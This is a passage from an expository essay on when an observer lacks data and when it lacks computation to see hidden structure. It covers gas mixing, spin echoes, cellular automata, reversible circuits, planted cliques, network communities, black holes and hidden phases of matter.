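Wentworth makes the same point with an example that involves no physics. Take a function with a million input bits and one output bit, and suppose somebody filled in its table by tossing a coin for every possible input. An observer has the whole table and knows all but 50 of the input bits. The unknown bits leave N = 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and the output for each was a separate coin toss. If a fraction 1/2 + δ of those outputs are 1, the observer should give the output a probability of 1/2 + δ of being 1. The typical size of δ is 1/(2√N) = 2⁻²⁶, or about 1.5 in a hundred million. A bit with such a small bias has an entropy of about 1 − (2/ln 2)δ², and the average of δ² is 1/(4N). So the observer's information about the output is, on average,

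(2/ln 2) × 1/(4N) = 1/(2N ln 2) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits.

Each further unknown bit halves this figure. Dora, who has unlimited computing time, would do no better, because the calculation already uses the whole table. Nearly all functions behave this way, except for a few, such as averages and majority votes, that tolerate some unknown inputs. Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would describe a gas by its energy and treat the rest as random. This argument supports convergence better than any argument from limited computation, because it applies to minds of every speed.

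The argument applies to forecasts from early measurements, but later measurements can change the diagnosis. Suppose the observer learns the outputs of 100 other random functions of the same million bits. A wrong guess at the 50 unknown bits matches all 100 outputs with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected number of wrong guesses that match is 2⁻⁵⁰. The data therefore almost certainly determine the unknown bits, and a search through 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possibilities would find them. With 128 unknown bits and 300 outputs, the data would also determine the bits, but nobody could carry out the search, so the observer would lack computation rather than data.

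In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) names three limits on what an observer sees of a reversible system: precision, spatial extent and computation. Ebtekar concentrates on precision and leaves a rigorous study of computation to later work. The paper's example is the baker's map, which stretches a square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it in two and stacks the halves. In binary, this shifts the digits of the horizontal position one place to the left, so at every step a digit that was too small to see comes into view. If the starting digits are random, the observer sees a series of coin tosses, even though the map is deterministic and reversible. If they are the binary digits of π, they look just as random, but a very short program can generate them. The digits that the map reveals can therefore be true noise or hidden structure.

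### A gas with a simple start

A gas can be simulated on a computer as a million cells, each empty or holding one particle, with a short, deterministic, reversible law that moves the particles. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) uses a small example of this kind. If 10,000 particles start in a block of 100 by 100 cells in one corner, describing the block takes about 13 bits, enough to give its two side lengths. After long mixing, the particles are scattered across the whole grid. There are about 2⁸⁰⁸⁰⁰ ways to place 10,000 particles in a million cells, so someone who knows only that the gas has mixed is uncertain by about 80,800 bits.

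The exact microstate, meaning the position of every particle, nevertheless has a short description. To print the state x_t after t steps, a program needs only the start, the law and the number of steps:

K(x_t) ≤ K(x₀) + K(law) + log₂ t + a few bits.

For a trillion steps, log₂ t is about 40, so if the law takes 1,000 bits, the whole description takes about 1,050, little more than one per cent of the apparent entropy. Janzing and colleagues credit the physicist Wojciech Zurek with the result that complexity grows only logarithmically when a simple law is applied repeatedly to a simple starting state.

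The gas resembles a pseudorandom generator in that a short recipe produces a long, disorderly output. But an observer who has the whole microstate and knows the law can recover the structure. The law is reversible and public, like a cipher whose key everybody has, so the observer can run it backwards for a trillion steps and watch the particles gather in the corner. This takes about 10¹⁸ cell updates, which the fastest supercomputers could do in minutes.

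For cryptographic hiding, the observer must lack either the law, which would then act as a key, or part of the state. Withholding part of the state can be effective, as the hash function SHA-3 shows. It scrambles 1,600 bits by a public, reversible procedure and outputs only a few hundred of them, and nobody knows a feasible way to work back from these to the input. Likewise, an observer who sees 900,000 of the gas's million cells can't just run the law backwards, because the gaps spread with every step. But there are so few simple starting blocks that the observer can try each one, run the law forwards and compare the result with the visible cells. If the gas had started in one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely patterns, nobody could try them all. The start must therefore be short enough for the visible cells to determine it, but drawn from too many possibilities for anyone to guess it.

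#### The beginning of the universe

Filan applied this case to the whole universe in the 2022 interview. Wentworth had argued that the atoms in Filan's body could not encode the state of everything else unless the rest of the universe had extremely simple structure. Filan asked whether thermodynamics didn't imply that the universe began in a low-entropy state. "Not that I know of," Wentworth replied. Filan asked whether such a state wouldn't be easy to encode, then moved on.

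Filan had a point, since physicists commonly assume that the universe began in a low-entropy state, and Aaronson takes this as given in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. If that initial state was also easy to describe and the law is deterministic, the rest of the universe has the kind of simple structure that Wentworth set aside, and Dora could deduce far more from a small region than he allowed.

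But low entropy does not imply a short description. Entropy here measures the size of the macrostate, the set of all microstates that share a few coarse quantities, and even a small macrostate can contain an enormous number of microstates. A litre of air has roughly 30 bits of entropy per molecule, and confining it to half of its container removes only one. If the gas is then released, fills the container and stays perfectly isolated, its microstate an hour later contains about one bit of hidden order per molecule, because running the physical law backwards would return every molecule to the same half. The other bits were random at the start and remain so. Filan's inference requires an initial state that was special in its exact details as well as in its coarse quantities, and quantum effects may have added randomness since.

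Janzing and colleagues prove a related result about the direction of time. If the initial state and the law are independent, meaning that knowing one does not shorten the description of the other, then a reversible law cannot make the state simpler, apart from a small constant. Given the law, the initial and final states have equally long descriptions, because each can be computed from the other. Independence means that this length is the full complexity of the initial state, and the final state can't have a shorter description without the law than with it. A mixed gas is not independent of the law that mixed it, because knowing the law shortens the gas's description from about 1,050 bits to about 50.

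### Mixing coffee

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated cream mixing into coffee. They filled the top half of a square grid with cream and the bottom half with coffee, then repeatedly swapped a random pair of neighbouring cells with different contents. Entropy rises throughout this process, but tendrils of cream appear and then vanish, and the researchers wanted a measure that would rise and fall with them. They averaged each cell with its neighbours, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream, and compressed the resulting picture with the file compressor gzip. They used the compressed size of this picture to measure complexity and the compressed size of the original grid to measure entropy.

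Entropy rose, while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and peak entropy in proportion to the number of cells. In a variant where the cream particles pass through one another, complexity also seemed to rise and fall, although mathematical analysis shows that it never becomes large there. Sorting the averages into three groups could create false complexity, because a row near a boundary between two groups switches back and forth between them.

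If the swaps are truly random, the mixed grid contains no cryptographically hidden structure, because every swap adds fresh randomness. A thoroughly mixed grid of 100 by 100 cells has about 10,000 bits of entropy, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that prints it. But computers usually take their random choices from a pseudorandom generator. The researchers wrote their program in Python. If they used its default generator, the Mersenne Twister, then the starting grid, the rule, the seed and the number of steps together describe the final grid in fewer bits than listing its cells, at least when the grid is large enough.

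The file size would not reveal the difference. Gzip looks for repeated strings and frequent symbols, so if it fails to shrink a file, that shows only that the file has few patterns of those kinds. The size of a compressed file sets an upper limit on a string's complexity but no lower limit. For the deterministic gas on a million cells, gzip would produce a file of roughly 80,800 bits or more, when the true complexity is about 1,050 bits. Aaronson and colleagues mention the objection that such programs estimate entropy unreliably, and answer that several of them produced similar curves. That agreement gives some confidence in the results for the visible tendrils, but little evidence about hidden structure, since the programs all search for similar patterns.

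Aaronson calls gzip a "rough-and-ready substitute" and argues that the definition of complexity itself needs a time limit. Without one, a deterministic cup of coffee never becomes complex, because its starting state, the mixing rule and the elapsed time are enough to describe even the most elaborate tendrils. He therefore limits the running time of two programs, one that generates states like the present one and one that uses those states to pick out the present state. He conjectures, without proof, that complexity defined this way rises and falls as people expect. If he is right, even the structure that people see in a half-mixed cup depends on a limit on computation, at least when the mixing is deterministic.

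### Spin echoes

In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn reported an experiment in which order seems to vanish and then returns. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms behave like tiny magnets that turn around the direction of a magnetic field. A radio pulse sets them turning in step, and together they produce a signal. Because the field is slightly stronger in some places than in others, some nuclei turn faster. The signal fades as the nuclei drift out of step, but a second pulse brings it back.

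In the simplest version, nucleus i turns at a rate ωᵢ, so its angle after a time τ is ωᵢτ. The second pulse reverses the sign of every angle. Each nucleus keeps turning at its own rate, and after another interval τ its angle is

−ωᵢτ + ωᵢτ = 0.

This holds for every nucleus at once. Two nuclei whose rates differ by ten turns a second are half a turn apart after a twentieth of a second, so their signals cancel. If the second pulse comes at that moment, they point the same way again a twentieth of a second later.

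An observer who measured only the total signal would have thought that no trace of the first pulse remained in the sample. This observer lacks data, because the total leaves out the individual angles. Somebody with a list of all the angles and rates could find the order with one subtraction per nucleus. The experimenter needs neither the list nor the subtraction, because a single pulse works on every nucleus whatever its rate. Spin echoes therefore hide order much less securely than encryption does, but they show that order can survive in a system after ordinary measurements no longer detect it.

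The echo weakens as the interval grows, because the nuclei disturb one another and drift to places where the field is different. A gas is harder to reverse. An experimenter would have to turn every molecule around precisely, and collisions would amplify any error. With the billiard balls, an error of one nanometre would spoil the return after about 26 collisions. So a process that seems irreversible may be reversible by a method nobody has thought of yet, much as a cipher that seems secure may be open to an attack nobody has found.

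### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. Stephen Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and

new value = left XOR (centre OR right).

Rule 30 updates a row of 0s and 1s by replacing each cell with its left neighbor XOR (the cell OR its right neighbor). OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111, and the pattern soon becomes irregular. In his essay *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Wolfram reports that no known method finds regularities in such output from the output alone.

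Anybody who has a whole row can nevertheless undo a step. The rule can be rearranged as

left = new value XOR (centre OR right).

The cells beyond the right-hand end of the row 1101111 were 0 one step earlier. Applying the rearranged rule leftwards from those cells gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is the previous row, 11001, read from right to left. Each step back takes about as much work as a step forward, so anyone who has a complete row and knows the rule and the fixed value of the cells outside the pattern can recover the earlier rows.

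The column of values below the starting cell is a better candidate, because an observer who sees only this column does not see the neighbouring cells. If the starting row is fixed, though, anyone who knows the rule can recompute the column. With a secret random starting row as the seed, the column could be a pseudorandom generator. The evidence for its security would be that known methods of breaking it fail. There is no proof that breaking it would solve a problem accepted as hard, such as factoring.

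Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it. This is a weaker property than being one-way, because an irreducible process can still be easy to reverse. Computing a million steps of an irreducible process takes about a million steps, which counts as efficient, whereas recovering a 128-bit seed takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials.

Irreducible processes can also be easy to predict in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to simplify the 256 simplest one-dimensional rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a rule that predicted these symbols exactly. In the disorderly rule 146, for example, they replaced each block of three cells with 1 if all three were 1 and with 0 otherwise.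 The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1, so large patches of 1s shrink at a steady rate.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible. Their simplification of rule 110 was trivial, though, because it tracks a pattern, 01010, that the rule never produces after the start. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they did not know whether limited computing power or something deeper was the cause. The failure is weak evidence of hidden structure, because they tried only small blocks and only summaries that follow an exact rule of their own. Other methods could easily predict many sequences that have no such summary. Their successes are more relevant to natural summaries, because they show that a system can have coarse regularities that everyone can use even when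 its details have no shortcut.

### Random reversible circuits

Collisions between molecules are local and reversible. Random reversible circuits share these two properties and can be analysed mathematically. Such a circuit applies many layers of gates to a row of n bits. Each gate acts on three neighbouring bits and either flips one or leaves it unchanged, depending on the values of the other two. Applying the same gates in reverse order restores the input.

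Timothy Gowers proved in 1996 that a reversible circuit with enough random gates looks random to an observer who sees only a few of its outputs. His gates could join distant bits. In *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024), William He and Ryan O'Donnell showed that gates between neighbours also suffice. For any k different inputs to a circuit on n bits in a row, the k outputs are distributed almost like k different random strings after about n × k² layers, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of layers must grow at least in proportion to n, since otherwise the first and last bits never affect each other. Information has less far to travel on a two-dimensional grid, for which *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) gives a depth of about √n × k³. For 10,000 bits, the factor that depends on size is therefore 100 on a grid, compared with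 10,000 in a single row.

These theorems hold even against observers with unlimited computing power, a stronger guarantee than is usual in cryptography. But they cover only k input-output pairs, and the circuit's depth must grow with k. In a circuit of 10,000 gates on 128 bits, each gate has at most 48 possible forms, so about 56,000 bits describe the whole circuit. Each input-output pair supplies up to 128 bits, so about 440 pairs should be enough for Dora to work out what the circuit does to every other input. Once she has that many, only the difficulty of the computation could protect the circuit.

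Nobody has proved that typical local, reversible dynamics hides structure cryptographically. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that reversible circuits that pass an appropriate statistical test on any four inputs are secure against all efficient observers. If so, quite shallow random circuits of gates acting on neighbouring bits would be cryptographically strong. He and O'Donnell prove that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient deterministic procedure that can only query a permutation of n-bit strings can decide whether a reversible circuit with at most n³ gates computes it. They obtain the hard cases by turning a pseudorandom generator into a carefully designed reversible circuit. So some local, reversible dynamics can hide structure cryptographically if one-way functions exist.

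The circuits also have an advantage over a gas, because the observer doesn't know which gates a circuit contains, and their arrangement works as a key. In a gas, the same law governs every collision, and anyone can learn it. A gas might be closer to the circuits if its container held many fixed obstacles in unknown positions, which would scatter the molecules differently in each container.

### Wolfram's account of the second law

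Wolfram argues that limited computation explains the second law of thermodynamics. In *A New Kind of Science*, he required only that the coarse description of a system be a less sophisticated computation than the system's own evolution. His later essay argues more generally that irreducible processes scramble a simple initial state, and that observers see the result as disorder, which they call heat, because they have too little computing power to trace the scrambling back.

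Wolfram supports this with simulations. A formation of hard spheres loses its order after hitting a wall, but chaos amplifies small errors in that system, so unmeasured digits could explain the disorder. He then uses hard squares that never rotate, which removes the amplification. A perfectly regular formation of squares bounces back and forth unchanged, but it also becomes disorderly after he alters some masses and positions. He then puts particles on a discrete grid, where there are no further digits to measure, and disorder still appears. For these systems he has a good case that disorder needs no outside source.

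His reversible rules also give a simple state in the middle of a run both a disorderly past and a disorderly future, so some disorderly states must turn into orderly ones. Observers don't encounter such states, he says, because preparing one would take more computation than they can do.

The main weakness is that the limit on computation is never given a definite size. A litre of air has on the order of 10³² collisions a second, so no computer could retrace even a moment of its history. But the work grows only in proportion to the number of collisions, which cryptographers would count as efficient. An observer who had every bit of the final state could in theory run the law backwards, and the difficulty comes from the size of the gas. A seed, by contrast, is infeasible to find even though it has only 128 bits. The spin echo also shows that some systems can be returned to an earlier state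 without any calculation.

In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) divide the possible states of a system into small cells. They define a state's entropy as the length of the shortest program that identifies its cell, corrected for the cell's size. They assume that the chance of moving from one cell to another depends only on the present cell. Entropy then rarely falls, and they conclude that it rises only when movement between cells is effectively random. Following Peter Gács, they treat the increase from deterministic scrambling as negligible. In the formula for the simple gas, that increase was 40 bits after a trillion steps, whereas the entropy of a macroscopic object exceeds 10²³ bits.

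On Ebtekar and Hutter's account, Dora would find the same second law as everybody else if she saw only the cells. On Wolfram's, an observer with unlimited computing power could see through the disorder. The two accounts agree about a discrete gas on a computer whose whole state is visible, because there Dora can recover the simple starting state. They differ about a real litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules. Nobody can measure all their positions and speeds, so the data runs out before computing power matters, which favours Ebtekar and Hutter. However, nobody has a general way to tell which physical systems satisfy their assumption about cells, even approximately.

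Critics have also objected to giving observers any role. Johnson (2024), in the blog post *Man-Made or Universal 2nd Law of Thermodynamics?*, complains that Wolfram turns a universal law into a man-made one. Johnson (2023) had earlier argued that the finite precision of physical processes is enough to explain irreversibility. Ice melted before there was anybody to watch it. Wolfram has a partial answer, because his observers need not be people. In *Observer Theory*, he counts anything that responds in the same way to many different states as acting like an observer. His example is a piston, which moves as one rigid object and so registers only the total force of the molecules. An engine that extracts work from a gas has the same limitation whether or not anyone is present. But a piston ignores the details because of how it is built, and giving it a faster computer would change nothing unless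 it could also measure and act on individual molecules.

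## Hidden structure that nobody designed

A litre of air looks like noise mainly because nobody can measure it completely. He and O'Donnell proved that structure stays hidden in circuits they had designed themselves. Hidden structure also appears in statistics and physics without any cipher. Statisticians study patterns in random networks that an exhaustive search would find but no known efficient method can. Physicists have begun to model black holes and unusual materials with dynamics that even an observer with a quantum computer couldn't tell from random.

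### A clique in a random network

Take 10,000 people and toss a fair coin for every pair to decide whether they know each other. Then choose 50 people at random and introduce them all to one another. They now form a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. The planted clique problem is to find the 50 from the list of who knows whom.

The list is enough to identify them. The expected number of cliques of k people that arise by chance is

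C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With n = 10,000 this is about 12 for k = 21 and 0.003 for k = 22, so chance cliques almost never have more than 21 members. The usual estimate, 2 log₂ n, gives 27, but it is accurate only for enormous networks.

Counting each person's acquaintances won't reveal the clique, because the introductions add only about 25 per member and the number already varies by about 50 around an average of 5,000. Better methods analyse the whole table of acquaintances at once. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews these methods and adds new ones. A standard method computes the table's largest eigenvalue and detects cliques of about √n people, or 100 here. An algorithm that Deshpande and Montanari published in 2015 finds cliques of 0.61√n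 in little more time than it takes to read the table. Kunisky and Mao lower this to 0.33√n, in about n^2.37 steps. These figures strictly apply only to very large networks, but they suggest that a clique of 50 among 10,000 people can be found.

An older trick makes this plausible. If you pick two people at random, both belong to the clique about once in 41,000 tries. When they do, they have about 2,500 acquaintances in common, including the other 48 members, and 48 is 0.96 times the square root of 2,500. Searching among these acquaintances is easier because they make up only a quarter of the network but include all but two of the clique's members.

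The difficulty appears as the network grows, because the size of chance cliques grows with the logarithm of n, while the size a clique must have for a fast method to find it grows with √n.

| People in the network | Largest chance clique | Smallest clique found in about n^2.37 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 21 | 33 |
| 100 million | 45 | 3,300 |
| 1 trillion | 71 | 330,000 |

Smaller cliques take longer to find. For a clique of 0.076√n people, Kunisky and Mao's best randomised method takes about n^4.2 steps. Among 100 million people, that means about 4 × 10³³ steps to find a clique of 760. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need more than 100 million years. The method counts as efficient only by the theorists' convention that any polynomial-time method is efficient. The exponent grows as the clique shrinks relative to √n. Under the planted clique conjecture, no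 polynomial-time method finds cliques of n^(1/2 − ε) people, for any fixed ε > 0.

The clique of 760 is also a natural latent. Suppose all the pairs of people are dealt at random into two piles. Given who is in the clique, every other pair is an independent coin toss, so the piles are independent and mediation holds exactly. Each pile also determines the clique. An outsider looks like a member only if they know every clique member they are paired with in that pile, which has probability (3/4)⁷⁶⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁵. With unlimited time, Dora would find the same 760 people in either pile, but Emil, a bounded observer, would not find them in either.

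But the clique is less well hidden than a seed. Once an observer has found a few dozen members, the rest are easy to find, so an exhaustive search needs only about n^(log n) steps. This number grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, calls planted clique one of the easiest of the hard problems for this reason.

### Groups in a network

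A clique involves only a few people in a large network, but in the stochastic block model, the standard model of a network with communities, the hidden structure involves everyone. Each of n people belongs to one of q groups. Two people in the same group are linked with probability a/n, and two people in different groups with probability b/n. An observer sees the links and tries to work out the groups.

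Two numbers describe the problem:

d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q and λ = (a − b)/(a + (q − 1)b).

The first is the average number of links per person. The second measures how reliably a link indicates group membership. When groups prefer their own members, following a link is like receiving a label that is correct with probability λ and otherwise chosen at random from all q labels.

This is the telephone game with many listeners. Start from one person and follow r links in every direction. This reaches about dʳ people, and an unbroken chain of correct whispers leads to about (dλ)ʳ of them. The number of people with any given label varies by chance on the order of √(dʳ). The surplus of the first person's label, relative to this variation, is therefore about

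(dλ)ʳ / √(dʳ) = (dλ²)^(r/2).

The signal grows with distance if dλ² is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1. Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found this threshold in 1966 while studying branching processes. With five groups, a = 20 and b = 5, each person has 8 links on average, λ is 0.375, and dλ² is 1.125. If a = 18 and b = 5.5, the average is still 8, but dλ² falls to 0.78.

Several teams have proved that efficient methods guess the groups better than chance above the threshold. Below it, the outcome depends on the number of groups. With two groups, the links don't contain enough information for anyone to beat chance. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, proved the same for three and four groups when people have enough links. In these cases Dora does no better than Emil. *Information-theoretic thresholds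 for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) describes a region in which nobody can even reliably tell whether a network has groups.

Four physicists (Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová) predicted in 2011 that, with five or more groups, the links in some networks below the threshold would contain enough information to beat chance, but no efficient method could use it. Other researchers have since partly confirmed the first half by proving that enough information exists in some networks with at least eleven groups that prefer their own members, and in some with at least five groups that avoid them. Mossel and colleagues proved the corresponding statement for the branching whispers whenever there are at least five labels. According to *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020), when there are many groups the information runs out only when dλ² falls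 to about (log q)/q. For 1,000 groups that is below 0.01, up to a constant factor.

#### A billion hidden bits

A denser network shows how redundant the hidden labels can be. Suppose 100 million people form 1,000 groups of 100,000, and two people have a link with a probability of 52% if they share a group and 50% if they don't. A version of the threshold for dense networks replaces dλ² with roughly

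n(p − r)² / (q² r(1 − r)),

where p is the probability of a link inside a group and r the probability across groups. Here it comes to 0.16, well below 1.

An observer who knew everybody else's group could easily place one more person, because that person has about 52,000 links to their own group and about 50,000 to any other, give or take 160. The network also contains enough evidence to determine the whole division. Specifying everyone's group takes about 10 bits per person, or a billion bits in all, while the links inside the groups carry about 5.8 billion bits of evidence. As in Shannon's argument about ciphertext, this much surplus evidence leaves only one possible division.

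If we again deal the pairs into two piles, each pile carries about 2.9 billion bits of evidence, enough to determine all but perhaps a dozen of the 100 million labels. Given the labels, all the links are independent. The division into groups is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and nobody designed it to be hard to find. It is the closest match in this field to the seed of a generator, though it is a billion bits long rather than 128. In sparse networks the match is looser, because nobody can be certain which group a person with only a few links belongs to.

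An observer who starts without any labels faces the noise of the entire network. The observer could count the acquaintances two people share. On average, two members of the same group share 40 more than two strangers do, but the count varies by about 4,300 from pair to pair. *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which the number of groups grows with n. It finds that efficient recovery is possible above the threshold, and proves that a broad class of methods fails below it as long as the number of groups is much smaller than √n (here 10,000).

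The groups differ from a seed in two ways. First, Emil can tell that something is there. Chin and colleagues show that detecting groups is easy when there are many of them. For example, the network contains more triangles than expected from its number of links. Second, more data can make it possible to find the groups efficiently, while no amount of extra printout does this for a seed. If the same 1,000 groups grew until the network had 625 million people, the threshold number would rise to 1, and beyond that point efficient methods should work.

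Leaked information helps the observer in both cases. If a fifth of the people announced their groups, an observer could place about 97% of the others by counting each person's links to the announced members of each group. Real networks often include such clues, such as people's schools or addresses, so their groups may be easier to find than the model suggests.

### Why researchers believe these problems are hard

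Nobody has proved that finding the clique or the groups takes more than polynomial time. As with one-way functions, a proof would show that P and NP differ. But Wein notes that researchers can't yet derive the hardness from the assumption that P and NP differ, which concerns only the worst possible inputs.

The main evidence is that large families of methods provably fail. One such family is polynomials in the data, where each link is recorded as 1 and each missing link as 0. Counting links is a polynomial of degree 1, and counting triangles is one of degree 3. A planted clique of k people adds about k²/4 links, while the total number of links varies by about 0.35n, so counting links detects the clique once k is much larger than √n. If k grows more slowly than n^c for some fixed c < 1/2, no polynomial of degree below roughly (log n)² succeeds.

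Polynomials of degree around log n can imitate many of the best known algorithms, including most methods based on eigenvalues, so a fast method for finding small cliques would probably need a new idea. Researchers have also ruled out natural forms of random local search, methods that see only averages over the data, and a powerful family of optimisation methods called sum-of-squares, though the sum-of-squares result doesn't quite reach √n. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) extends the lower bounds for averages and for sum-of-squares to networks with many planted structures. Other researchers have shown that the near-solutions form separate clusters, and *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) describes the empty region between the clusters as a barrier to efficient algorithms.

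Reductions show that many of these problems are hard if one of them is, but they don't show that any of them is hard. For example, a fast method for certain cases of sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of high variance that involves only a few variables, would also give a fast way to find small planted cliques. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* gives a reduction for a simplified dense version of the block model that matches the Kesten–Stigum threshold up to a constant factor, but it starts from a stronger assumption than the usual clique conjecture.

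Structure that many methods miss can still be easy to find. Take 10,000 unknown bits and 100,000 equations, each giving the parity of three of the bits. Low-degree polynomials can't tell equations with a common solution from equations with random right-hand sides, and several other families of methods fail too. But the elimination method taught in school solves the equations in a reasonable time. Wein replies that elimination fails if even one equation in a hundred is wrong, because 10,000 equations then contain about 100 errors on average.

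Sam Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that low-degree polynomials do as well as any efficient method on symmetric problems that tolerate some noise. A 2025 counterexample based on error-correcting codes refuted this, and researchers have not yet agreed on a repaired version. The clique is more vulnerable to an unexpected algebraic method than the groups in the block model are, because the links within a clique follow an exact rule. Every link in the block model is random, which leaves such a method little to use.

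### Quantum states that look random

The state of n quantum bits takes about 2ⁿ numbers to describe, and nearly all such states would take an astronomical number of steps to prepare. In 2018 Zhengfeng Ji, Yi-Kai Liu and Fang Song defined pseudorandom quantum states, the quantum counterpart of a generator's output. A short key selects a state that a quantum computer can prepare quickly. An observer who receives many copies of the state, but not the key, can't efficiently tell it from a state chosen uniformly at random from all possible states. The observer gets many copies because measuring a quantum state disturbs it, so a single copy reveals little.

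Ji, Liu and Song showed that pseudorandom quantum states can be built from any one-way function that resists quantum computers. Because these states are deliberately constructed, the result leaves open whether any natural process scrambles matter as thoroughly as a cipher scrambles a message.

#### The volume of a wormhole

Adam Bouland, Bill Fefferman and Umesh Vazirani argued in 2019 that black holes might have hidden structure that nobody designed. They worked within the physicist Juan Maldacena's 1997 proposal that a universe with gravity and a certain kind of curved geometry, called anti-de Sitter space, is equivalent to a quantum system without gravity on its boundary. Physicists call the translation between the two a dictionary.

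The dictionary raises a puzzle about wormholes that connect two black holes in such a universe. These wormholes keep growing for an exponentially long time, but the quantities one would ordinarily measure in the boundary system soon stop changing. Leonard Susskind proposed in 2014 that a wormhole's volume corresponds to the complexity of the boundary state, meaning the number of steps needed to prepare it.

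Bouland (2021), in *Pseudorandomness and the AdS/CFT correspondence*, compares the argument to a block cipher, a common method of encryption that alternates a fixed public scrambling with the insertion of a secret key. If somebody disturbs the boundary system at regular intervals and lets it evolve in between, the evolution does the scrambling and the pattern of disturbances acts as the key. Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani proved that the resulting states are pseudorandom if the evolution has no structure that an observer could exploit. They conjecture that the states are also pseudorandom under the real evolution. If so, nobody who lacks the pattern can efficiently tell how long the system has been evolving.

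On the gravity side, the wormhole's rough volume is easy to compute. A program could simulate many observers inside it who meet in pairs or exchange messages to find out whether they are close together, and then combine their reports. No real person could collect these reports, but the calculation is efficient if a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical process. So either the dictionary is exponentially hard to compute, or quantum gravity contains processes that quantum computers can't efficiently simulate.

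This is Alice and Bob's translation problem, with a dictionary that nobody can feasibly compute. The hidden quantity, the volume, is a single coarse number that is easy to see in one description, but nobody has shown that it meets the conditions for a natural latent.

The wormhole is an uncertain example of natural hidden structure. The scrambling would be natural, but somebody has to make the disturbances, and our universe is not anti-de Sitter space. Physicists also disagree about what the result means. Susskind has suggested that horizons always conceal such extreme complexity from outside observers. Kim, Tang and Preskill regard the complexity as useful, because it stops anyone at the boundary from tampering with the inside of a black hole.

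#### Pseudorandom dynamics and event horizons

An event horizon is the edge of a region from which no signal can escape. A pseudorandom unitary is a quantum operation that is efficient to carry out but that no efficient observer can distinguish from a completely random one. Engelhardt, Folkestad and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cryptographic Censorship* that if the evolution of the boundary system is approximately a pseudorandom unitary for some set of states, the matching universe must contain an event horizon, at least for typical states.

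The proof considers a learner who can prepare simple states, watch how they evolve, and use the results to predict how a new state will evolve. An earlier theorem shows that every efficient learner makes a substantial error on average, so some measurable quantity must differ between the prediction and the truth by an amount that doesn't shrink as the system grows. But an efficient learner can work out everything in the region that an outside observer can probe, for example by sending in an instrument and reading it when it returns. The quantity the learner gets wrong must therefore lie outside that region, which means there is a horizon.

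The observer fails for different reasons in the two descriptions. In the universe with gravity, an observer outside the horizon is missing data. In the boundary system, the data are all there, but the observer does not have enough computing power.

If the assumption holds for ordinary black holes in such universes, hidden structure is common in them and nobody has to design it. Engelhardt and colleagues give reasons to believe the assumption. Physicists already model black holes with random dynamics because black holes scramble information thoroughly. But truly random dynamics would take an exponential number of steps, while gravity should be efficient to simulate. Pseudorandom dynamics can look random and still be efficient, which makes them a plausible model, but nobody has derived pseudorandom dynamics from the equations of gravity.

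### Phases that nobody can recognise

In the magnetic phase of a material, atoms far apart point the same way. The direction they share is the kind of large-scale fact that redundancy-based accounts are meant to capture. Schuster, Kufel and colleagues (2025) show in *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* that a system can have this kind of order even though no efficient observer can detect it.

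Their simplest example needs no quantum mechanics. A coin toss sets every atom in a row to 0 or every atom to 1. One random bit is added for each atom, and the row is divided into patches of, say, 128 bits, half atoms and half random bits. Each patch is then scrambled with its own secret key, in a way that treats 0 and 1 alike. Anyone with the keys can unscramble a single patch, read the result of the toss, and know the direction, 0 or 1, of every other patch. Given the toss, the patches are independent. The direction is therefore a natural latent with one bit of entropy, shared by patches at any distance.

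An observer without the keys sees noise, even after collecting many samples scrambled with the same keys. Without the random bits, each patch would show only two patterns, and anybody could see which patterns occurred together. With 64 random bits in each patch, it takes billions of samples before a pattern repeats. Small patches don't hide the structure, since a patch of 20 bits has only 2,048 patterns and an observer could tabulate them all.

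In the quantum version, the scrambling also entangles the patches with one another. Schuster and colleagues prove that distinguishing the phases takes time that grows exponentially with the range of correlations, roughly the distance over which parts of the system influence one another. The result applies to a large share of known phases, including several with no classical counterpart. They assume that no quantum computer can solve learning with errors in less than exponential time. That problem is to solve a large system of linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors. The phase stays hidden because these errors make elimination fail.

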